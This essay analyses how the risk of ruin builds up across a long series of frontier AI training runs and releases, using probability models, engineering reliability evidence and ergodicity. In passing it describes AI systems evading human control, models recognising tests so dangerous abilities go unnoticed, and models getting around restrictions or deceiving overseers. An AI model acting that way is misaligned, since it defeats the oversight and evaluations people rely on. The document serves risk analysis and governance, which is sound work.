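# Repeated catastrophic gambles and exit conditions in frontier AI development

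## Why a series of AI releases can be riskier than any one of them

Frontier AI development means building general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of it. Each company trains a model, uses it internally, releases it to the public, and starts on a stronger one. Many AI researchers, including some at these companies, think a sufficiently capable model could cause an irreversible disaster. If they are right, it isn't enough to ask whether the next model is safe enough, because every new model adds another chance of a disaster that has to happen only once. A company can reasonably judge each of its models acceptable and still be contributing to a series of releases that will probably end in disaster.

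### Models and steps

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use a British government definition of a frontier system as a highly capable general-purpose one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models. They note that an earlier version of the definition said "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", a model stops counting as frontier once better ones arrive. GPT-4 was among their examples in 2024 but would not be now. The series of frontier releases therefore has no built-in end and continues until someone or something else stops it.

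Koessler and her co-authors think the risk could come largely from a few high-stakes decisions inside the companies, such as whether to begin a final large training run or whether to deploy a model. Risk managers call these go/no-go decisions. Each one is about whether to take a step, which may be a larger training run, an internal deployment (the company's staff start using the model, typically to write code and do research) or a public release (anything from a chat app to a file of model weights that anyone can download).

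Training belongs on that list because models can now run code or use tools during it. Some of the tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts, involve these actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A single model can therefore account for three steps.

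### How a company decides on one step

Developers usually rely on capability thresholds. Before testing a model, they write down an ability that would make it dangerous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' written policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, for instance, covers a model that could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

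Next the company tests the model and tries to draw out its full abilities. If the model falls short of the threshold, the company goes ahead with the step. If the model reaches it, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs or guarding the weights more closely, and checks whether they work. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes much the same process, in which reaching a threshold triggers more scrutiny, more safeguards or both.

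Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

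"Sufficiently" is a matter of judgement, and some risk remains. The same framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for "accepting any residual risks". Koessler and colleagues point out that any company making such a decision necessarily accepts some level of risk. They imagine a deployment that adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor succeeds in acquiring a biological weapon. When they wrote, companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

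Testing cannot settle whether a release is safe either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

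This is a reasonable way to decide about one model, but the comparison covers only that model. A company's fiftieth model has to meet the same standard as its second.

### What counts as ruin

Repetition matters most when the possible loss is ruin, meaning a loss after which the series cannot continue and nobody can recover anything. After a recoverable harm, even a very large one, people can repair some of the damage, learn from it and go on.

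What OpenAI calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, covered in ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), is an example of a recoverable harm. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused the frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed its workloads one by one to determine which could safely resume. This cost money and delayed research, but OpenAI survived the incident and could respond to it.

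Ruin could result if AI systems evaded human control and caused large-scale harm on their own, a possibility that Koessler and colleagues describe as more speculative. If people never regained control, there would be no review afterwards and no next model with better safeguards.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths. Existential risks are the catastrophic risks that threaten humanity's long-term potential, so size alone does not distinguish them. Several million deaths would be among the worst events in history, but the survivors could still change course, so only existential risk counts as ruin. Company policies use much lower thresholds. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, one OpenAI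 document sets the bar for "systemic risk" at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident.

A catastrophe of this kind would ruin everyone, so the risk accumulates across all companies' releases. Bankruptcy, by contrast, would end only one company's series of releases and leave its competitors' running.

The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. If this is right, a harm that is recoverable on its own can still make that collapse more likely, and surviving an incident would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

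### Step risk and state risk

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes state risks from step risks. According to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another. The length of the transition does not generally determine how dangerous it is, so there is no presumption for or against delaying it.

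Bostrom's step is much bigger than a company's. For AI, it is the transition to a world with superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats that transition as a single gamble rather than a series. In its account, total risk jumps when the first superintelligence appears and then probably stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or the new system can prevent all others.

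Companies are approaching whatever transition AI brings through a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and nobody can say beforehand which of them, if any, will be the one that matters. For the people making the decisions, this is a series of smaller step risks, which accumulate with the number of steps, whereas state risk accumulates with time.

Training carries mostly step risk, since the worry is that an ability or a tendency appears that nobody has dealt with before. (A long run also keeps a poorly understood model active for its whole duration, so there is a little state risk in it.)

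A release begins a period in which people can use the model. As long as the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can restrict it or withdraw it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to do this, from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. It excludes open-source models because such restrictions are largely unenforceable for them. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot end the period of use that the release began.

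Continued operation mostly carries state risk. O'Brien and colleagues observe that testers cannot foresee every use and that some harms take time to develop. Outsiders also find ways to get more out of a model than its makers did, for instance by connecting it to tools. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, Company A raises the number of prompts customers may send each hour after a long period of safe commercial use. Automated agents that used to stall several minutes into every hour become practical and spread. Journalists then discover that opposition forces have been using them to destabilise a small country's government. Nobody in this case trained or released a new model, and probably nobody at Company A would have thought of the new limit as a step.

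Stopping new steps would therefore not reduce the risk to zero, because the models already in use would still carry state risk. The world would also still face state risk from natural and human-made dangers unrelated to AI, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* counts longer exposure to them as a drawback of delay. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged these background risks to be low compared with the step risk from AI.

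### Fifty steps at one per cent

Suppose that each release carries a 1% chance of ruin. This figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one. Taking that risk once may look tolerable, because the chance of ruin is small and the new model may do a great deal of good.

If there are fifty such steps, each with an independent 1% chance of ruin, humanity's chance of getting through all of them is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%. The chance of ruin at some point along the way is therefore about 39.5%.

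No one ever faces the 39.5% risk in a single decision. Whoever approves the fiftieth step faces a 1% risk, just as the first person did, and can also point to 49 good outcomes. Fifty steps is a plausible number, since the twelve companies with a published safety policy at the end of 2025 would take 48 if each took four.

The total risk depends heavily on the assumed 1% risk per step, though. If the risk per step is 0.01%, the total over fifty steps is about 0.5%, and someone who believes the steps are that safe has far less reason to worry about the series. The 0.01% figure comes from an example by Koessler and colleagues, which concerned a biological weapon and so need not mean ruin. Estimates of AI risk are currently too unreliable to show whether 1% or 0.01% is closer to the truth.

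### Stopping, delaying and pacing

An exit condition is a circumstance in which a developer or government has said in advance that it will stop taking further steps. A resumption condition is what somebody must show before the steps may begin again. Together they distinguish a stop from two milder measures, delay and pacing. A delay moves a step to a later date, but everyone still expects it to happen. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up.

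In August 2026, OpenAI used a delay, pacing and a resumption condition at the same time. Besides the cyberattack, it had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The delay was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. The pause was part of a wider slowdown in scaling, or pacing, while the company strengthened its monitoring and security. OpenAI also applied a resumption condition on a small scale by keeping many Astra workloads off until each met a new security standard.

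The largest planned training run is harder to classify. OpenAI put it on hold to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment is the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. The hold comes closest to a stop with a condition for resuming. But OpenAI did not specify in the announcement how much evidence would be enough, and "before proceeding" suggests that the company expected to go ahead.

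If each of fifty steps carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of ruin over the whole series is 39.5%. Delaying every step by two weeks doesn't change that total if nothing else changes. If developers use the extra time to halve the risk of each step, the total falls to about 22%. If they instead stop for good after ten steps, it falls to a little under 10%, even though each of those steps is as dangerous as before.

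Real releases differ from one another and may not be independent, so their combined risk still has to be worked out. Deciding how much of that risk to accept is harder, because the models bring benefits and refusing every gamble has drawbacks too. If there is a point at which developers should stop, it also matters whether any company or government has said in advance where that point is.

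## How small risks add up, and what past survival shows

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Fifty steps that each carry a 1% risk of ruin give a 39.5% chance of ruin overall, because the chances of survival multiply. Humanity's chance of surviving two steps is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, which leaves a 1.99% chance of ruin. Adding the two risks would give 2%, which is slightly too high because ruin can happen only once.

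For a series of any length, let p₁ be the risk of the first step, p₂ the risk of the second, and so on up to pₙ. Then:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Each p is the probability that a step causes ruin, given that no earlier step has. The formula is therefore exact even if the steps are dependent or differ in risk. Independence becomes an assumption only when the same 1% is used for all fifty steps, which implies that surviving the first 49 gives no evidence about the risk of the last.

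By the same formula, keeping the total risk at 5% over fifty equally risky steps means limiting each step to 1 − 0.95^(1/50), which is about 0.10%, or one in a thousand. At 1% a step, the total passes 5% at the sixth step and 50% at the sixty-ninth.

The total risk matters for decisions that govern the whole series, such as a rule about when to stop, but it overstates the value of preventing a single step. Preventing one of the fifty steps raises humanity's chance of survival from 60.5% to 61.1%, reducing the 39.5% total risk by only about 0.6 percentage points. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) counts a focus on cumulative risk among the errors people make when they estimate the value of reducing existential risk.

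### Risks that shrink fast enough

Nothing about frontier development brings the series of gambles to an end, and humanity can't survive an endless series if the risk at each step stays constant, however small. At 0.01% a step, the total risk reaches 39% after five thousand steps and keeps climbing towards certainty.

So the risk has to keep falling, and fall fast enough. If no single step is certain ruin, the chance of surviving an endless series of steps is above zero exactly when the per-step risks add up to a finite sum. If p is the risk at one step, 1 − p is never more than e^(−p), so the chance of surviving every step is at most e raised to minus the sum of the risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance shrinks to zero. Conversely, 1 − p is at least e^(−2p) whenever p is no more than one half, so a finite sum keeps the chance of survival above zero.

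If the risk starts at 2% and halves at each step (2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on), the risks sum to 4%, and the cumulative risk never exceeds about 3.9% even if the steps go on for ever. If the risk at step n is instead 2%/n, the risks still start at 2% and 1% and shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so ruin is eventually certain.

"In the end" can be a very long time, though. With risks of 2%/n, the total is 8.6% after fifty steps and 25% after a million, and it takes some 600 trillion steps to reach even odds. For any series that companies will actually carry out, the size of the sum matters more than whether it is finite. What the condition does rule out is the comfortable idea that a low risk is good enough if the releases never stop. (A decision to stop satisfies the condition immediately, because a step that nobody takes carries no risk.)

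Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call a similar demand the "Perfection Barrier" in *AI Survival Stories*, a philosophical study of how humanity might survive advanced AI. They argue that the standard of safety would have to be extremely high because even small risks build up over thousands of years if they are not perfectly correlated. The argument is somewhat weaker over a few decades and a few dozen models.

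### When the steps share a cause

That qualification can greatly change the answer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that every step of AI development is harmless and a 10% chance that each step carries a 10% risk of ruin. The first step then carries a risk of 10% × 10%, or 1%, as before. But the total risk over fifty steps is only about 10%, because there is a 90% chance that none of the steps is dangerous.

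The formula gives the same answer if we use the correct risk for each step. Surviving ten steps lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 10% to 3.7%, so the eleventh step carries a risk of 0.37%. After thirty clean steps, the risk of the next one is below 0.05%.

If the risk per step is constant but unknown, the total risk is always lower than it would be with the average risk at every step. Depending on how the risks are related, fifty 1% risks can add up to anything from 1%, if they all materialise together or not at all, to 50%, if at most one can materialise.

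Where AI falls between these extremes depends on what would cause the disaster. If the danger comes from something all frontier models share, such as a training method that reliably produces systems hostile to human control, the steps will all turn out the same way. If it comes from separate failures, such as a badly configured test environment at one company and stolen model weights at another, the steps are closer to independent. Cappelen and colleagues expect something nearer the second case, with different systems working in different places under different kinds of oversight. But companies copy one another's methods, so some common cause seems likely, and 39.5% is probably too high a total for fifty steps that each look like a 1% risk at the outset.

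The lower total is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the dangerous case fifty steps bring ruin with a probability of 99.5%, and more than half of that probability falls in the first seven. Developers could learn which case is real by going ahead, but in the dangerous case they would find out too late. A test that could tell the two cases apart before the first step would remove the entire 10% risk, provided developers acted on it.

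### Climbing towards an unknown threshold

In the examples so far, a release is risky simply because it is one more release. Another possibility is that things go wrong once capability reaches some unknown level. Economists have studied this problem for the climate, where warming past some unknown temperature might set off an irreversible change. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) finds the best carbon tax using a model in which the policymaker learns about the threshold by watching how the climate responds.

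In an earlier working paper, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, Lemoine and Traeger (2012) give the probability explicitly. They treat temperatures the world has already reached as safe, and assume that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the highest temperature so far and an upper bound, 4.27°C in their main case. The risk in the next period is then the planned rise divided by the remaining distance to the upper bound.

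Suppose the threshold for catastrophe is equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1. If development has reached x safely, moving to y carries a risk of (y − x)/(1 − x). Moving from 0 to 0.1 carries a 10% risk, but moving from 0.8 to 0.9 carries a 50% risk because the threshold must then be between 0.8 and 1. Safe progress rules out a threshold at the levels already reached, but it also raises the risk of the next step of the same size.

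In this model, the chance of survival depends on how far up the releases go, not how many there are, so climbing in small steps is no safer. Going from 0 to 0.1 in two moves of 0.05 carries a 5% risk and then a 5.26% risk. The chance of surviving both is 0.95 × 0.9474, or 0.90, the same as for a single move. The intermediate terms always cancel, so the chance of surviving a climb from x to y is (1 − y)/(1 − x) however many steps it takes.

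Small steps reduce the risk if there are warnings and developers heed them. Suppose a clear warning appears whenever a developer has come within 0.05 of the threshold, and the developer then stops for good. A single leap from 0 to 0.5 carries a 45% risk, because it skips nearly all the points where a warning could have appeared. Five steps of 0.1 carry a 25% risk. Ten steps of 0.05 carry none, because the developer always lands in the warning zone first. If the developer misses or ignores the warning half the time, the risk of those ten steps rises to 25%. The case for gradual release therefore depends on two further claims, that dangerous capabilities produce early warnings and that companies would stop when they saw them.

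The uniform distribution is only a convenient assumption. Lemoine and Traeger point out that the probability assigned to the part of the range nobody will reach can represent the chance that there is no threshold, and someone who considers AI mostly harmless could put most of the probability there. Capability is also much harder than temperature to place on a single scale, and better safeguards might move the threshold.

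Each of these models can start with a 1% risk, but the risk then follows a different path in each. The table compares independent steps, the common cause described earlier, and a risk that climbs to 0.5 in fifty steps of 0.01. Each row gives the risk at one step if all earlier steps went well.

| Step | Independent steps | Common cause | Unknown threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 1% | 1% |
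| 11th | 1% | 0.37% | 1.1% |
| 31st | 1% | 0.05% | 1.4% |
| 50th | 1% | 0.006% | 2.0% |
| Total over fifty | 39.5% | 9.9% | 50% |

Given the same record of thirty steps without a catastrophe, someone who believes in the common cause thinks the next step is about thirty times safer than someone who believes in the threshold thinks it is.

### Harm that arrives late

All of this assumes that developers find out at once whether a step was safe, but they may not. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) distinguish between when a catastrophe is triggered and when it occurs. They compare this to skating on thin ice, where a skater has some time to turn back after the first crack appears, and the severity of the accident depends on how far the skater still is from shore when the ice breaks. The planner in their model is worse off than the skater because the planner learns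 of the catastrophe only when it occurs.

The planner therefore has to reckon with what Liski and Salanié call the legacy of the past, meaning the probability that past steps have already triggered a catastrophe, given that none has occurred yet. Suppose a developer goes from 0 to 0.2 on the scale above, and that any catastrophe takes two years on average to arrive, with a delay that follows an exponential distribution. Right after the step, the legacy is 20%. After t years without a catastrophe it is:

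legacy = 0.2 × e^(−t/2) / (0.8 + 0.2 × e^(−t/2))

Two quiet months reduce the legacy only to 18.7%. It falls to 8.4% after two years and 2% after five. If the developer goes on to 0.3 after two years, the legacy rises back to about 20%. It fades only if the experiments stop, so a company that releases a new model every few months never gets a clear result from the last one.

In this model, the best response to a high legacy depends on how much pulling back would reduce the damage. If it would reduce the damage greatly, the best policy is to retreat at first and perhaps resume later, when enough time has passed without a catastrophe. If pulling back would achieve little, a high legacy makes the planner bolder, because the benefits are worth enjoying while they last. Liski and Salanié call this bolder response fatalism. It depends on their assumption that nobody can stop a catastrophe once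 it is under way. That assumption is far from obvious for AI, because people might still withdraw a dangerous model before it did lasting harm.

### What thirty clean releases prove

Suppose that developers have made thirty frontier releases and none has caused ruin. If each carried the same independent risk x, the probability of that record would be (1 − x)^30. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, start from the same expression when they assess software for nuclear plants and self-driving cars. Setting this probability to 5% gives x of about 9.5%. If the risk were any higher, thirty releases without ruin would have had less than a 5% chance of happening, so the record gives a 95% upper bound of about 9.5% per release.

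Thirty releases in a row without a catastrophe are very weak evidence that the risk is low. They barely rule out a per-release risk of 9.5%, which would be appalling. The probability of such a run is 74% if the per-release risk is 1%, and 99.7% if it is 0.01%. Someone who initially thought these two risk levels equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 57%.

It takes 299 releases without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on the risk per release down to 1%. Keeping the total risk over fifty releases within 5% requires a risk of about 0.10% per release, and it would take about 2,900 releases without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound that low. The fifty releases would therefore end long before anyone could establish from their record that they had been safe enough.

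Engineers have faced this problem before. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) recalls a 1990s argument that civil aviation required more safety than any practical amount of test operation could demonstrate, so substantial confidence had to come at least partly from other evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a response called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys self-driving cars in stages, limiting the early risk while safe driving provides evidence for expanding. An AI company can do the same for harms that grow with the number of users. Staged deployment helps less against loss of control, which might begin with a single copy of a model, and it works only if a failure at one stage still leaves the chance of a next one.

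The 9.5% estimate also depends on the thirty-first release resembling the first thirty. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a clean record is worth after conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven through autumn and winter without failure and must now drive in spring and summer. The assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old. Even so, under the most cautious assumptions consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 clean runs in winter are worth only about 120 in summer, and further winter runs add less and less.

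That case is favourable because the car and the roads are the same and the weather is probably better. A new frontier model is a different system, and its makers have deliberately given it abilities that the old one lacked. At the same rate as the winter runs, thirty past releases would count as fewer than four. That exact rate need not apply to AI, but it is hard to see why the true rate would be higher.

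Correlation also makes a record of success harder to interpret. Salako and Zhao show that when an assessor doubts whether test results are independent, a perfect record can sometimes give less confidence than a record with some failures. A very reliable system is likely to produce an unbroken run of successes, but so is a system that works well while conditions stay favourable and then fails repeatedly. They also find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can have even less after a long run of successful tests. It is natural to doubt independence for frontier models, since most releases so far have had broadly similar users and the world has had time to adapt to each one.

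### How near misses breed confidence

If disasters are too rare to count, developers can count the events that come before them. A near miss shows that some of the steps leading to disaster can happen, but people often take it as evidence of safety.

The best-known account of this mistake comes from the physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but officials accepted the risk of further damage because those flights had returned safely.

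On one space shuttle flight, hot gas eroded a seal to a depth of a third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a seal would fail only when cut a full radius deep, so NASA officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared the seal to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. He argued that such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The seals were not supposed to erode either, and since nobody understood why they did, nobody could predict how deep the erosion would go next time. Feynman wrote that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette "is little comfort for the next".

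The risk at each step combines the chance that something goes seriously wrong with the chance that people then fail to contain it. A near miss proves that serious problems happen, even though people contained this one. After one success in one attempt at containment, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next attempt fails is still 95%. If the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident counts as a near miss, OpenAI's recovery from it is very weak evidence that it would recover from the next one.

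Standards can also weaken while everyone believes they haven't changed. American aviation rules counted a crack in an engine's turbine blade as a failure. Such cracks kept appearing in the space shuttle's engines, and the programme eventually counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. Feynman observed, "With this definition no engine has yet failed." An AI company could produce an equally clean record by changing its definition of a serious incident after having one.

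### Can survivors trust their own record?

Another problem with using survival as evidence is that only survivors can do it. Whatever the risk was, anyone left to look back on thirty releases will see thirty without ruin. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) raised this problem in *Anthropic Shadow* for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and nearby exploding stars. They argued that people who judge such dangers by how often they have happened will systematically underestimate the ones that leave no observers behind.

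Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that the effect biases estimates drawn from the historical record. A numerical example shows one reason for doubt. Suppose each release carries a 10% risk of ruin in a thousand worlds and a 0.1% risk in another thousand. After thirty releases, about 42 of the dangerous worlds and 970 of the safer ones are left. All the surviving worlds have the same clean record, but about 96% of them are of the safer kind. If survival counts as evidence, then it is evidence of safety, just as it would be for an outside observer. The worry about bias returns only for someone who takes their own existence as given and refuses to treat it as evidence.

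The outsider's view seems more reasonable, but the choice makes little difference for AI releases. Thirty clean releases either provide no evidence of safety or leave an upper bound of 9.5% on the risk, and neither comes close to showing that the risk is as low as 0.10%. Near misses and contained failures are better evidence here too, because people survive them whether the underlying risk is high or low.

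### Amodei's objection: AI is not a set of dice

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the comparison with gambling in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He recalls people who imagined AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", with a fixed and random probability of disaster. He considers this fundamentally wrong because the size of the risk depends on what people do. Whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The risk will never be exactly zero, he says, but the right choices can make it very small.

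Unlike the odds on a die, the risk at each step of AI development may fall as developers learn, and an estimate that repeats today's risk fifty times leaves this out. Suppose better methods halve the per-step risk after every ten steps, starting from 1%. The cumulative risk over fifty steps is then 17.7% instead of 39.5%, and if the halving continues forever, it levels off just above 18%. Careful work could in principle keep the sum of the per-step risks finite, as long-run survival requires.

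But the chances of surviving each step still multiply when they vary. In that example, the first ten steps alone carry a 9.6% risk, which no later improvement can undo. Choices can also raise the risk. If each new model is more dangerous than the last, and the risk starts at 1% and grows by 5% of itself per step, the total over fifty steps is about 88%. Even if care makes the risk "very small", it will still add up, though slowly, if it then stays at that level.

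Cappelen and colleagues give a reason to expect the risk to vary from step to step. They accept that AI might help make AI safer, so that safety improves faster than danger grows much of the time. But new capabilities will sometimes appear that existing safeguards don't cover, and the risk will be high during those periods. They call this "Equilibrium Fluctuation". If 45 of 50 steps each carry a 0.01% risk and the other five each carry 3%, the total risk is 14.5%, nearly all of it from those five. In this example, the total depends more on a developer's few riskiest releases than on its typical standard of care. Cappelen and colleagues add that when a system does turn out to be safe, its developers tend to use the safety margin to build a more powerful one.

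The writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that developers can make the risks much worse by blundering, and that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems. But he disputes that good operations and moderate caution are enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. The complaint seems fair, because the risk could depend on developers' choices without anyone knowing which choices would make it small. Amodei himself says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, so it matters what evidence could show that the risk is falling.

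According to Feynman's report, for example, the shuttle's main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 failures in the first half of that time and three in the second. If the failure rate had been constant, the chance of three or fewer failures in the second half would have been only about 1%, so the engines had almost certainly improved. Feynman still expected at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, or about a 1 in 500 chance per engine per mission, because some of the repairs might not have fixed the true cause.

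AI developers could similarly count serious failures, such as a model getting around a restriction or deceiving its overseers, and see whether they become rarer from one model to the next. The counts would be comparable only if the definition of a failure stayed fixed and people searched just as hard each time. Even then, the counts could fall while the danger stayed the same if models recognised when they were being tested. It would also help if a company predicted before each release how many failures it would find. Several accurate predictions in a row, especially about models with new abilities, would suggest that the company understood what it was building.

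Even then, the comparison with the engines is generous to AI. Their failure rate fell because engineers kept working on the same design, and Feynman attributed most of the early failures to the design being new. Every frontier model is to some extent a new design and may have its own early failures.

### Damage that builds up

A series of steps can also become more dangerous because the world around it gets weaker. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* contrasts the accumulative hypothesis with a "decisive" one, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Most discussion of existential risk from AI has been about decisive events, such as a superintelligent system that turns on humanity. Under the accumulative hypothesis, the causes are harms that people usually treat as matters of ethics or social policy, such as manipulation,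 disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the loss of jobs to automation. These harms interact and wear down political institutions, markets and trust until a fairly modest shock sets off a collapse.

"Accumulative" risk is easily confused with cumulative risk. With fifty independent chances of disaster, the cumulative probability rises with each chance, but surviving 49 of them doesn't change the risk from the fiftieth. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, damage also builds up, so survivors of 49 disruptions face the next one with weaker defences. The formula still gives the total probability, but the earlier damage raises each later p.

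This makes a clean record misleading. Suppose the risk per step starts at 0.1% and doubles after every ten steps as resilience wears away. The chance of getting through the first thirty steps is about 93%, so a clean record is likely at that point. But the next twenty steps carry a risk of more than 21%.

A delay may help even if developers do nothing to make the next step safer, because it gives institutions time to recover and people time to adapt.

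Finally, it is much harder to say which step is to blame. The shock that sets off the collapse might be a war or a financial crisis unrelated to any AI release. A company that examined each of its models separately could truthfully report that none of them could cause a catastrophe. To detect this kind of risk, someone would have to measure the condition of the institutions, between releases as well as before them.

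## Ergodicity: why an average over many worlds can mislead a single one

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the chance of ruin against the good the model may do. The usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. The total is the expected value, which is the average result if developers in many copies of the world made the same decision. But a series of gambles can have a high expected value and still end badly in nearly every copy.

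### Two kinds of average

An ensemble average is the mean of a quantity across many parallel copies of a process at one moment, as the number of copies grows without limit. A time average is the mean for a single copy over an increasingly long period. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, treat a quantity as ergodic if its ensemble average stays constant and its time average converges to that value with probability one. The idea comes from physics, where the average speed of all the gas molecules in a chamber at one instant equals the average speed of one molecule over a long time.

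A gambler's wealth is not ergodic if it tends to grow or shrink, but the change in wealth per round may be ergodic. Suppose a gambler wins $50 when a fair coin lands heads and loses $40 when it lands tails. The change averages $5 a toss, both across many gamblers on one toss and for one gambler over many tosses (as long as the gambler can always borrow to cover a loss), so the expected value is a good guide to the long run in this game.

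### Peters's coin

The physicist Ole Peters uses a coin that works in percentages instead. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth and tails takes 40%. The growth factors per round are:

average over many players: (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05

one player over many rounds: √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

The players' mean wealth therefore grows by 5% a round, while the typical player's shrinks by about 5.1%. The typical player loses money because a long series contains roughly as many heads as tails, and one head and one tail, in either order, turn $100 into $90.

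The gap appears after only two tosses. Four players who each start with $100 and each get a different one of the four possible sequences end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their mean is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money.

The blogger Jason Collins simulated 10,000 players who each tossed this coin 100 times. They finished with a mean of $16,697 and a median of 52 cents, and 86% of them had less than they started with. The richest player held 70% of all the money. After 1,000 tosses, even the mean had fallen to $24. The expected value after 1,000 tosses is more than $10²³, but it depends on runs of luck so rare that none of the 10,000 players had one.

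Whether most players end up ahead depends on how their winnings combine. If the coin adds and subtracts fixed dollar amounts, about 86% of players with unlimited credit are ahead after 100 tosses, but about 86% are behind if it adds and subtracts fixed percentages of their current wealth.

In the percentage game, the change in dollars is no longer ergodic, but the change in the logarithm of wealth is. The logarithm changes by an average of about −0.053 a round, which corresponds to the factor of 0.949. Peters and Gell-Mann conclude that a rational person should maximise the growth of wealth over time, which in this game means refusing the bet.

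### Shrinking wealth and ruin

A player in Peters's coin game never loses everything, because multiplying by 0.6 never gives zero. Even a player who has fallen to $36 is back above $100 after three heads in a row. Zero would be an absorbing state, one that the process can enter but never leave, because a 50% increase would still leave the player with zero.

A game can also have an absorbing state without any multiplication. In the dollar game, a player who starts with $100 and cannot borrow goes broke if the first three tosses are tails. More than half of such players eventually go broke, even though each toss gains them $5 on average. The rest get so far ahead that they never go broke. Surviving an endless series of gambles requires the risk of ruin to fall fast enough, and theirs does as they play.

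A catastrophic AI step resembles multiplying by zero, since nobody could win anything back afterwards. The benefits of AI may still multiply from one step to the next, so a series of steps may combine compounding gains with the risk of a permanent loss. Suppose each successful step makes the world 10% better off and each step carries a 1% risk of ruin. After 50 steps, the expected value is 71 times the starting value, but 39.5% of the possible worlds have nothing, while the survivors have 117 times the starting value. After 500 steps, the expected value is about 3 × 10¹⁸ times the starting value, but 99.3% of the possible worlds are ruined.

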